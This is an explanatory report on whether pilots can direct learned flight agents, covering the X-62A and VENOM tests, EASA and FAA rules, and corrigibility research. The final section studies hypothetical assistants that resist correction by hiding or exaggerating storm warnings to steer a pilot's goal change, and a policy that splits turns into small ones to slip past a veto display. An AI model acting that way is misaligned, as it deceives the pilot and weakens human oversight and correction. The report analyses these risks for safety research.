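The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program in 2019. The program's test problem was the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. In DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), program manager Dan Javorsek envisioned AI handling the split-second maneuvers while the pilot directed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft.

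DARPA's web page for the program, *ACE*, describes how people and machines might divide the work. A person may set the overall strategy, prioritize targets and choose the weapon, while the autonomous system works out the maneuvers and tactics. In the descent example, the pilot would choose the airport and the agent would fly the approach. A battle manager must therefore be able to change an agent's goal during a fight, for example by giving it a different target.

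Javorsek said the fights would become harder only after pilots were confident that the agents could handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". DARPA planned to finish with full-size crewed and uncrewed aircraft dogfighting as a team.

### The simulated trials of 2020

Eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16s against each other in the finals of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Heron Systems' agent won, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, as *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) recounts. The pilot flew against the agent in a virtual-reality simulator and did not supervise it, so the result showed that an agent could fight well but did not test whether a pilot could direct one.

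*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes another finalist's agent, which had several learned policies, each specialized for a different part of a fight, and a selector that switched between them. The agent made the selection itself in the trials, but a pilot could in principle tell the selector to use only some of the policies, much as operators in the Air Force's spacecraft project could choose among agents trained beforehand.

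### The first flights

Agents from two programs flew the X-62A 12 times between December 1 and 16, 2022, according to The Aviationist. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought beyond visual range, while the ACE agents practiced dogfighting. Every opponent was simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four developers whose agents took part in the ACE flights, and reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

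*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the ACE agents commanded the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does. In an F-16, those commands are requests to a flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces and keeps the unstable airframe steady. The agents received their opponent's position and motion directly, as a list of probably fewer than 100 numbers, so they did not have to find the opponent with sensors.

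Search, an Air Force test pilot, also notes that the developers had to work with a fixed task and a fixed set of observations and actions. Search does not mention an input for a pilot's instructions, and the agents could not have responded to instructions without one. The test teams could vary the starting conditions and the simulated opponent, and a safety pilot on board could take control if anything went wrong.

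### The agent, the safety pilot and the safety trips

A 2022 upgrade gave the X-62A enough computing power to run the agents but left the jet's "safety trips" unchanged. According to The Air Current, this monitoring system dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 safety limits, and the AI had control only under tightly constrained conditions. The safety pilot has an independent way to disengage the agent.

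The arrangement is a form of run-time assurance, but its limits protect the aircraft and its crew rather than enforce the pilot's wishes. Suppose the pilot instructs the agent to stay above 12,000 ft on one flight because of cloud below. The agent could disobey by descending to 11,500 ft and still be well within all 200 limits. The pilot could end the descent by switching the agent off, but that would also stop everything else it was doing.

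### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the agents flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting. A safety pilot who noticed a collision course that late would have had almost no time to disengage the agent and turn away. The team therefore needed protection that worked earlier, and Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* describes its efforts to write safety algorithms for the agent.

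The safety pilots never had to disengage an agent during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the campaign had only 21 test flights, according to Kohler. Even if all of them had included a dogfight, a disengagement rate of up to 13 percent per flight would still be plausible. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, sometimes within a day, so the flights did not all test the same system.

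Fighter pilots practice under training rules, and a call of "knock it off" ends the fight when continuing would be unsafe. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the developers, lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 ft among the criteria for ending a fight. Shield AI describes near-zero safety violations as a top priority, but this is an aim, not a measurement. Breaking Defense reports that DARPA claimed in a video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials withheld the agents' win-loss record on national security grounds. Outsiders also cannot judge how strong the safety result is without a list of the rules and a record of how close the agents came to breaking each one.

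The 10,000 ft minimum is the same kind of constraint as the pilot's 8,000 ft floor over the ridge, except that the team set it before the flight. Keeping to it shows that an agent can maneuver hard while following a fixed rule, but not that the agent would respond if a pilot raised the minimum to 12,000 ft during the fight.

On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A's front seat during an autonomous flight (Defense Daily, *Kendall Flies in Front Seat of X-62A VISTA*). *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the jet maneuvered at more than 550 mph while pursuing a crewed aircraft. The flight showed that senior officials had confidence in the agent and its safeguards. Shield AI describes Kendall as observing the agent rather than directing it.

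The battle manager DARPA imagined in 2019 was still some way off. Two weeks before Kendall's flight, ACE program manager Ryan Hefron told reporters that a dogfight in which a human and an AI pilot worked together was still a future milestone.

### Measuring the pilot's trust

DARPA also wanted to measure how much pilots trusted the agents and to calibrate that trust, so that pilots relied on an agent where it performed well and watched it closely where it did not. Air Force test pilots made many flights in L-29s, which are two-seat training jets. The flights were meant to show whether a pilot would leave the dogfight to an agent and concentrate on managing the wider battle. The University of Iowa had fitted the jets with sensors that recorded the pilot's physiological responses, which gave researchers clues about trust.

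The Test Pilot School followed this with a simulator event in January 2023 and planned further trust tests in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA's 2023 account describes these methods but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the pilots trusted the agents too much, too little or about the right amount. The sensor data would also need careful interpretation, since either a hard turn or doubts about the agent can raise a pilot's heart rate.

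Even good trust scores would not show that pilots could direct the agents. A pilot might trust an agent that ignores every instruction, as long as it usually does what the pilot wants anyway. The L-29 experiments resembled the battle manager's job more closely than the dogfights did. Researchers could have used them to study direction by asking pilots to change the agent's task during a fight and recording what the agent did next.

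### Changing an agent between flights

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced tests from a project called Have Remy, in which an agent flew the X-62A through a missile-evasion scenario. People had a larger part in shaping this agent than published accounts describe for the dogfights. The Aviationist reports that Test Pilot School students defined the scenario, influenced the agent's training and tried the agent in an F-16 simulator before it flew. The training used billions of simulated missions, and engineers could revise the agent and load the new version into the aircraft within hours. The students flew more than 100 test points.

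Pilots can direct a learned agent by asking engineers to change it between flights, but this takes hours. A student who disliked how the agent turned could request a different turn and test it on a later flight. In the descent over the ridge, however, the pilot needs to change the turn before the aircraft makes it. During the missile-evasion flights, test pilots could still disengage the agent if necessary.

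The students also gave feedback on software that monitors how closely an agent's behavior in flight matches its behavior in simulation. A cockpit assistant could use such a monitor to warn the pilot when it was outside the conditions it was trained in. To answer "unable", the assistant would also need to identify a particular instruction as the problem.

Lockheed Martin presents the project as proof that people can monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. The pilots could disengage the agent, which supports part of this claim, but The Aviationist's account includes no case of a pilot giving the agent a new instruction while it was maneuvering.

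### Twenty-seven intercepts

In the HAVE HEAT program of April 2026, an agent flew the X-62A into position to intercept a T-38 training jet, using data from a real sensor pod that tracked the jet's infrared signature. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) gives the same figures and calls the intercepts successful. Neither gives the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

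HAVE HEAT was a clear advance on the earlier flights, in which the agents received their opponent's position directly. But intercepting a single aircraft is a weak test of whether the crew can direct the agent. If the T-38 is the only target, an agent that follows the order "intercept that aircraft" flies the same way as one that intercepts whatever it detects. The robot policies that succeeded almost as often without instructions also had only one evident task. A stronger test would include a second target and let the crew choose which one the agent intercepts.

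### What is public about HAVE HOLIDAYS

A second program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran alongside HAVE HEAT. It tested "enhanced safety rules to prevent autonomous vehicles from violating user-established operational limits", according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The program also put an outside developer's agent and new computer hardware on the jet.

InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on a Defense Blog article, calls the limits test HAVE DREIDEL and attributes the software to 3Laws Robotics. According to the report, the operator sets the limits.

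These accounts give the purpose of the test and who supplied the software. They do not include results, a list of the limits or how many times an agent tried to cross one. It is also unclear who the "user" was. It could have been, for example, an engineer who entered an altitude floor before takeoff or a pilot who changed the floor during a maneuver, but only the second would show direction in flight.

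Even a complete success would not show whether the agent had adapted its plan to a new limit or kept issuing commands that exceeded it. Test engineers could find out by recording how often the software altered the agent's commands before and after the limit took effect.

### Pilots commanding uncrewed aircraft

Pilots have had more to direct in tests of uncrewed jets. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which would fly with crewed fighters, and companies have rehearsed this with the MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that an F-22 pilot had sent control directions to an airborne drone through a cockpit interface in a 2025 flight. The drone, an MQ-20, flew a mock combat mission at the pilot's direction (TWZ, *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*). A spokesperson for General Atomics, which was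 competing for an Air Force contract at the time, told Defense One (2025) that the demonstration was believed to be the first of its kind with an F-22.

A test in February 2026 came closer to ACE's goal. An F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone over a data link to fly combat air patrols and respond to simulated threats, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. Guarding an area and engaging a threat are different goals, so the pilot could assign the drone tasks and leave the flying to its software. The published accounts of the X-62A flights do not describe a pilot doing this.

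In another test, a pilot in an F-35 used a tablet to send commands to an MQ-20 in flight. General Atomics states that the F-35 was on the ground, although the headline of The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) might suggest that it was flying. The test therefore showed that the commands could reach the drone by satellite, but not that a pilot could manage the drone while flying a fighter.

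The drone's software, TacACE, carries out such commands using a set of skills, so the pilot's job resembles calling a play. It is unclear from the accounts whether a learned policy flew any of those skills. If the skills follow hand-written rules, the tests are evidence about the interface and the data link, like most of the Playbook experiments, but not about directing learned behavior. The tests are also demonstrations, so they show that a drone can follow an order, but not how reliably it does so or what happens when the pilot reverses the order halfway through.

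### The VENOM F-16s

The newest AI-flown jets are ordinary F-16s that the Air Force has modified under its VENOM program. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that there are six. They began flying in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one in the air in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. A human pilot handled the takeoff and stood ready to take over.

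DARPA (2026) says the pilot can switch between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". The July flight is direct evidence of at least one handover to a learned system, because a person took off and an agent flew later. King, in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, describes the pilot's role as overseeing the flight and starting or stopping the autonomy in real time.

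King also says that engineers planned to use an F-16 simulator on the ground to confirm that the autonomy could not exceed its limits, whatever commands it received. A pilot would want the aircraft's structural limits to take priority over an instruction. But the test concerns commands that the system must refuse, and a pilot also needs to know which commands it will carry out.

DARPA expects pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft eventually. It plans to test several agents on the VENOM jets in a successor program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, and says those tests will help prepare for such teams. So far, the reported flights of the X-62A and the VENOM jets provide much stronger evidence that pilots can override a learned agent than that they can direct it in other ways. No public report of these flights describes a pilot changing an agent's goal or preference partway through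 a task, and the one reported test of user-set limits has no published results.

### A change of target in flight

The X-62A could provide some of the missing evidence. In a repeat of HAVE HEAT with two T-38s, the crew could order the agent to intercept one, then switch it to the other partway through. Matching flights without the second order would show which aircraft the agent would have chosen anyway. Testers would need to give the second order at several points in the maneuver, because learned robot controllers have followed late changes much less reliably than early ones.

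They would also need many flights. Even if a crew had changed the target during all 27 HAVE HEAT intercepts and the agent had complied every time, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10 percent. A test of an altitude floor could use the same flights. The crew would raise the floor from 10,000 to 12,000 ft while the agent was still high enough to comply, then check its path and how many times the safety software had to correct it.

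The Air Force is choosing its next X-62A experiments. InternetUA reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, although the organizers had wanted to identify only three research scenarios. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* lists collaboration with airborne agents among the things the upgraded jet will be able to test.

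## What proof of directability do regulators ask for?

A company that wants airlines to use its learned flight assistant has to convince a regulator that the assistant is safe. EASA has described the evidence it would expect, although none of its AI-specific expectations were binding by September 2026. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, gives the fullest description and lists objectives for companies seeking approval. Many of these objectives concern how a pilot communicates with the system, but few call for proof that the system then does what the pilot told it.

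### Who decides at each level

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them.

| Level | Who decides and acts | In the descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The AI informs or suggests, and the pilot decides and acts | The AI suggests a turn and the pilot flies it |
| 2A, cooperation | The AI can choose and carry out actions toward the pilot's goal, in tasks that designers assigned to it beforehand | The AI flies to the pilot's airport while the pilot watches |
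| 2B, collaboration | The pilot and the AI share a goal and can reassign tasks during the flight | The pilot takes over the speed and gives the AI the radio |
| 3A, advanced automation | The AI decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely | Someone on the ground steps in if necessary |
| 3B, advanced automation | The AI decides and acts without supervision | Nobody steps in |

At Level 2, the pilot keeps "full oversight and override capability" at all times and remains accountable for the flight. A learned policy that flies the descent under a pilot's supervision falls under Level 2.

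EASA illustrates Level 2B with a descent in which the AI manages speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. A task can pass between the pilot and the AI, but only one of them can have it at a time. That principle suits switching control better than blending commands, because a system that averages two turn commands gives the pilot and the AI the same task.

### What the objectives cover

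EASA's concept paper has 25 objectives on teaming and interaction, and the teaming ones are mainly for Level 2B. Several objectives match the directives in the descent.

EASA expects the AI to give feedback early enough for the pilot to double-check or block an action. If an action will affect the rest of the flight, the AI should notify the pilot beforehand. EASA's example is lowering the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. When the AI proposes a better plan in a complex situation, it must be able to "process and act upon a proposal rejection from the end user".

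Another objective covers changes in who does a task. A pilot might give the AI the radio for the rest of the flight, or ask it for a single check during a busy moment. Neither request changes the flight's goal, as an instruction to go to a different airport would. None of the 25 objectives deals specifically with a pilot who replaces the goal halfway through a maneuver.

Speech gets the most attention. The system must acknowledge what the pilot intends, and it should show its interpretation clearly enough for the pilot to spot a mistake easily. A readback generated from the command itself would do that. The system should also detect when the pilot has misunderstood it, for instance when the pilot repeats a request or corrects an action soon afterwards. If speech works badly, pilots must be able to turn it off and use another method. EASA does not accept a mute button alone, because the information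 still has to reach the pilot.

One EASA objective is that, in time-critical situations, the AI should detect poor decisions by the pilot, then alert the pilot and assist. EASA suggests stress in the pilot's voice as one possible clue. It asks for an alert, not a takeover, but a pilot with a good reason that the system cannot detect may have to give an instruction despite the alert.

Of the four tests in the opening section, EASA's objectives are strongest on accepting and interpreting a directive. On the third test, EASA expects the system to act on an instruction but gives no success rate and does not ask for a comparison with the same flight without the instruction. On the fourth, the system should warn the pilot about unsafe operating conditions and diagnose its own failures. A system that does both might still not reply "unable" if it is working properly, the weather is normal and the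 pilot has set a floor that the aircraft can no longer keep.

### Where the rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. EASA says they are meant to apply the requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation. The consultation ran for four months, until March 10, 2026, according to EASA's comment tool, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that it would last three.

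The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it applies to supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data. It leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for later. The proposal would therefore exclude most of the flight policies described so far, which used reinforcement learning, but a policy trained only to copy recorded flights could qualify.

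*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, lists further exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. It also reports requirements on human direction, which cover explanations, shared awareness of the situation, changes in who does which task, and ways to manage errors. These closely resemble the concept paper's objectives.

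In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had still not responded to comments on the proposal. A second proposal, planned for 2026, had not appeared by then. It will adapt the general framework to particular areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. A blog post on its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that people can override the system at any moment at Level 2. For Level 3, the post describes two substitutes for a pilot monitoring the system. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring.

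Remote oversight can fail to ensure directability when the AI records an instruction incorrectly. If the AI records an altitude floor of 8,000 ft as 6,000 ft, it will descend through 8,000 ft without detecting an error that would trigger an alert. A separate oversight system could catch the mistake if it received the instruction independently.

The first approvals will probably not test directability. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection as the likely first applications. Both inform the pilot, who still flies the aircraft.

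### The FAA and industry standards

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which engineers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It favors introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relies on industry standards where possible.

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the FAA asks designers to avoid that term and treat automation as a tool. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because EASA also tries to avoid personifying AI and writes of its "situation representation" instead of its awareness. But the FAA's framing may be more useful to a tester, who can ask what each control on a tool is supposed to do and check whether it does.

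Two kinds of standard are relevant to the evidence. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have a joint committee on machine learning, whose process standard is numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2024, EASA was following the standard's progress and expected to use the finished version to complete its own guidance. The ASTM practice described earlier covers run-time assurance.

### What an applicant could show

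Conventional certification traces software back to written requirements. Nobody can trace a neural network's parameters this way, so EASA proposes learning assurance. The applicant has to show, with adequate confidence, that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements in conditions it did not train on. A company could apply learning assurance to an assistant that takes an altitude floor and a comfort weight as inputs.

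Proof of directability would begin with the operating domain, a description of the conditions in which the system should work. EASA asks for one for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) proposes processes and formal notation for writing both.

The acceptable range for one parameter can depend on another, which matters a great deal for directives. A floor of 8,000 ft, an altitude of 8,200 ft and a descent of 50 ft per second may each be acceptable, but an aircraft that can add only 0.1 g can't stop that descent before it reaches the floor. If the domain marks this combination as impossible, the assistant has a basis for answering "unable", but that doesn't show what the policy will do with the remaining combinations.

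Next, the company could show that its training data cover the directives. Dividing altitude, rate of descent, speed, wind and distance to the ridge into ten bands each gives 100,000 combinations. Adding ten bands for the floor and ten for the comfort weight raises the total to 10 million. If the pilot may change the floor during flight, counting ten bands for the old floor as well raises it to 100 million. Engineers would sample these combinations rather than fly them all, but a data set that covers the flight conditions well can still include very few of their combinations with directives.

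Good coverage shows that the input varied, but the network may still not have learned to use it. The behavior can also fail at values between those tested, as happened with some learned turns.

Formal verification can close such gaps in small networks. Take a network with just two internal units, which receives the height *m* above the pilot's floor, in feet, and commands a rate of descent *r*, in feet per minute:

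$$r = 5\max(0,m) - 3\max(0,m-100)$$

The company wants to prove that *r* never exceeds 800 when the aircraft is within 200 ft of the floor. Each "max" term is either off (zero) or on. From 0 to 100 ft, only the first is on, so *r* = 5*m*, which is at most 500. From 100 to 200 ft, both are on, so *r* = 2*m* + 300, which is at most 700. This proves that *r* stays below 800 at every height in the range, including heights that nobody tested.

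With *n* units, however, there can be up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 units. Verification software can skip most of them, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network. The proof also covers only the command. An aircraft already descending at 3,000 ft per minute may break the floor even while the network correctly commands 700. To rule that out, engineers must analyze the network and the aircraft together.

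Finally, the company could put a verified monitor around the policy. This is the strongest evidence for the altitude floor, because the guarantee holds under the monitor's assumptions even if the policy doesn't use its input. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the policy uses that input. It also doesn't help with a smoother ride or a new destination.

### Are the rules too demanding?

Developers have most reason to complain about the limit on risk. Aviation engineers give each component a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B, C and D as the consequences become less severe. In the 2024 paper, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only below level B, and unsupervised learning only at level D.

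Engineers can normally justify a lower assurance level for one component if an independent one guards against its failure, but EASA does not allow this for learned components. Read literally, the rule excludes any learned controller whose failure could be catastrophic, even if a fully verified monitor guards against that failure, although run-time assurance is meant for that situation.

EASA set the ceiling because it has little experience with these systems and lacks accepted methods for the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It promises to revisit this limit. According to mefby, the proposed third issue would let a system shown to make operations safer drop one level, but not where a failure could be catastrophic.

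EASA also acknowledges that some objectives require more than current technology can do. An assistant that reliably acted on ten fixed phrases could be useful even if it couldn't detect a pilot's misunderstanding or stress in a pilot's voice.

### Or too loose?

The opposite complaint is that an applicant could meet every interaction objective with a system that pilots can hardly direct. The display might acknowledge each instruction, explain each action and offer a veto while the policy continued its old task, as some robot policies did. An applicant who tested only ordinary descents to the usual airport could miss this failure.

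The promise that a pilot can override the automation "at any time" is also weaker than it sounds, since a pilot close to a hill may have only seconds to take over. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations, but gives no way to measure this.

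Both complaints can be right, because the first is about which systems may apply and the second is about what they must prove. The second matters more for directability. The ceiling keeps the most dangerous systems out for now, but EASA intends to raise it. A learned controller with more authority would then be assessed against objectives that still don't measure whether it obeys the pilot.

The missing test would be inexpensive. For each kind of directive in the declared domain, the applicant could run matched simulated flights with and without the directive, including some where it changes mid-maneuver. The applicant would then report how often the aircraft complied and how often the assistant correctly answered "unable". About 300 pairs without a failure would support a compliance rate of at least 99 percent for the conditions sampled. That rate is far too low for a minimum altitude above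 a ridge, but the test would reveal a preference slider that has no effect. EASA had not yet issued its responses to comments in September 2026, so it still had time to add such a requirement.

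## Is directing a cockpit assistant a case of the corrigibility problem?

A regulator can require that pilots be able to override an assistant at any time. AI safety researchers also worry that a capable system might act to prevent the override. They call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or working around them. Much of this research concerns machines far more capable than a flight controller, so it is debatable how much of it applies to a cockpit.

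### Why a machine might resist correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible system. It tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

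*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why people may need to change a system's goal after deployment: they specified the goal badly, the system learned the wrong thing from its training, or they now want something else. The third is routine for pilots, who may choose a suitable airport and then have to divert because the weather there worsens.

A machine might resist a change of goal even without a survival instinct. Suppose an assistant plans ahead to collect as much reward as possible, and it gets 10 points for landing at the original airport but nothing if the pilot switches to another. Any action that makes the switch less likely, such as leaving a storm warning off the display, raises its expected reward. According to Soares and colleagues, this remains true even if the system can infer that its designers intended a different goal, because it still ranks its options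 by the goal it has.

Designers could award the assistant points for accepting the switch. With 4 points, it would still gain by preventing the switch, and with 15 it would gain by provoking one, perhaps by exaggerating the storm. It gains nothing either way only when the award is 10 points. Researchers call this utility indifference, and *Human Control* (2023) points out that it falls short of corrigibility. An indifferent system may have no incentive to make sure it has received the correct instruction or to maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown, so an indifferent assistant could leave a dead disconnect button unreported.

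### A game about deferring to the pilot

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests making the machine uncertain about what the person wants. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The third option resembles management by consent.

Suppose a shortcut through a gap in the clouds is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 to the pilot, and only the pilot can tell which. If the assistant acts at once, the average value is (40 − 60)/2 = −10. If it stops, the value is 0. If it defers, the pilot allows the good shortcut and blocks the bad one, so the average value is (40 + 0)/2 = 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than acting at once or stopping.

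If the pilot makes the wrong call with probability *p*, the value of deferring becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 40(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(-60p) = 20 - 50p$$

which is better than stopping as long as *p* is below 0.4. A pilot could be wrong more than a third of the time and still be worth asking. But this depends heavily on how sure the assistant is:

| Assistant's probability that the shortcut is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if *p* is below |
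|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | 20 − 50*p* | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 36 − 42*p* | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 39 | 39.6 − 40.2*p* | 0.015 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 − 40*p* | Never; at most a tie |

An assistant that is 99 percent confident would bypass a pilot who is wrong one time in 50. That makes sense if its confidence is accurate, but if the confidence comes from a faulty model, the assistant stops deferring in the cases where it needs correcting. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes this objection to systems that learn a person's goals from behavior. Such systems may ignore a shutdown command if their model of the reward is wrong, so they still need a working shutdown button. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any distribution of beliefs and human errors.

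Flight also changes the payoffs, because an aircraft can't stop in midair and the gap in the clouds may close while the pilot is thinking. If waiting lowers the payoff by 15 points, deferring yields 5 − 50*p*, and the assistant should defer only if *p* is below 0.1.

### What overrides can teach a policy

Most of the flight policies described so far do not calculate whether to defer, but overrides during training can still affect them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, which gives the robot an unintended incentive to stay indoors.

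Whether a policy picks up this bias depends on how the training program assigns credit. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value *Q* of an action from the reward *r* it brings and the value of what follows:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

To estimate an action's value, Q-learning uses the best available next action, and Sarsa uses the next action taken. Suppose a path toward the ridge leads to a turn worth 10, but in half the practice flights a pilot overrides the turn with a maneuver worth 2. Leaving out discounting and intermediate rewards, Q-learning values the path at 10 and Sarsa values it at 6. If another path is worth 8 and never prompts an override, Sarsa learns to take that path and avoid the place where the pilot intervenes.

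Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning avoids this bias under certain conditions. One condition is that the learner can still explore, so some overrides must not take effect early in training. They also repair Sarsa by crediting the action the policy would have chosen without the override. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes the repair as a corrective reward, which Q-learning does not need.

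Flight researchers often use neither method. Bøhn and colleagues trained their drone controller with proximal policy optimization, a policy gradient method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies policy gradient methods, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this. A safety system that intervenes during training can also introduce a bias. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) bounds the resulting loss by a term proportional to the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. An overcautious filter can therefore reduce performance even when the policy is good.

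Pilots would not always want this bias removed. If they kept overriding the turn because it led into rough air, the policy should learn to avoid that turn. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the reward correctly, so an override gives no information about the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the same override as evidence about what the person wants. Designers have to decide which interpretation applies. They could ask pilots why they intervened and then change the reward deliberately, instead of letting the policy learn from every override.

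More worryingly, the policy could learn to avoid the veto while still making the turn. Suppose training subtracts a point for each veto, and the display shows pilots only upcoming turns of more than 10 degrees. The policy can then score higher by splitting a 30-degree turn into four turns of 7.5 degrees, because the pilot won't see them in advance. Vetoes would fall, and a tester might mistake that for an improvement.

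### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility in every situation where the agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward and the reward wrongly gives positive scores to some catastrophes. Nayebi's alternative uses five scores, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

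If the system has to learn these scores, the proof gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that grows in proportion to the learning errors. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, including one modified by an attacker, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. It is feasible, however, to check for violations within a limited number of steps.

The top-ranked score rewards waiting for approval and penalizes acting without it, so an assistant that maximizes it asks before every action. A flight controller that adjusts the elevators 20 times a second can't ask each time. Designers could apply the ranking to whole plans, such as a new route, and leave the small corrections to the controller. Nayebi lists robotic control as an area that needs further work because its actions are continuous.

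Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that some solutions to the problem reduce performance too much. One example is a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. In their test worlds, an agent could press a button to get more time to collect coins. The trained agent chose at random between a short run and a long one, so it often missed coins it could have collected. An airline would not accept an assistant that was neutral between finishing a descent and handing control back to the pilot halfway through.

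### Does this apply to a flight policy?

Changed goals, vetoes and limits are all corrections. The split turn shows that a policy can learn to get around a correction without any concept of a pilot, as long as its reward increases when it is corrected less. In this respect, directing a cockpit assistant closely resembles the corrigibility problem.

But the argument about resisting shutdown applies only to a system that has some way to resist. Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that the problem emerges only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. A flight network puts out only control commands, so it can't disable the disconnect button or the X-62A safety pilot's separate means of disengaging it. If engineers freeze the network before it enters service,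 it also can't learn from overrides on real flights unless they later retrain it on recordings of those flights.

The separate circuit protects only the pilot's ability to take control from the policy at any time, though. This solves the shutdown problem for a narrow flight policy, but not the problem of changing its goal, because a new destination or a request for a smoother ride has to pass through the policy or its planner to have any effect.

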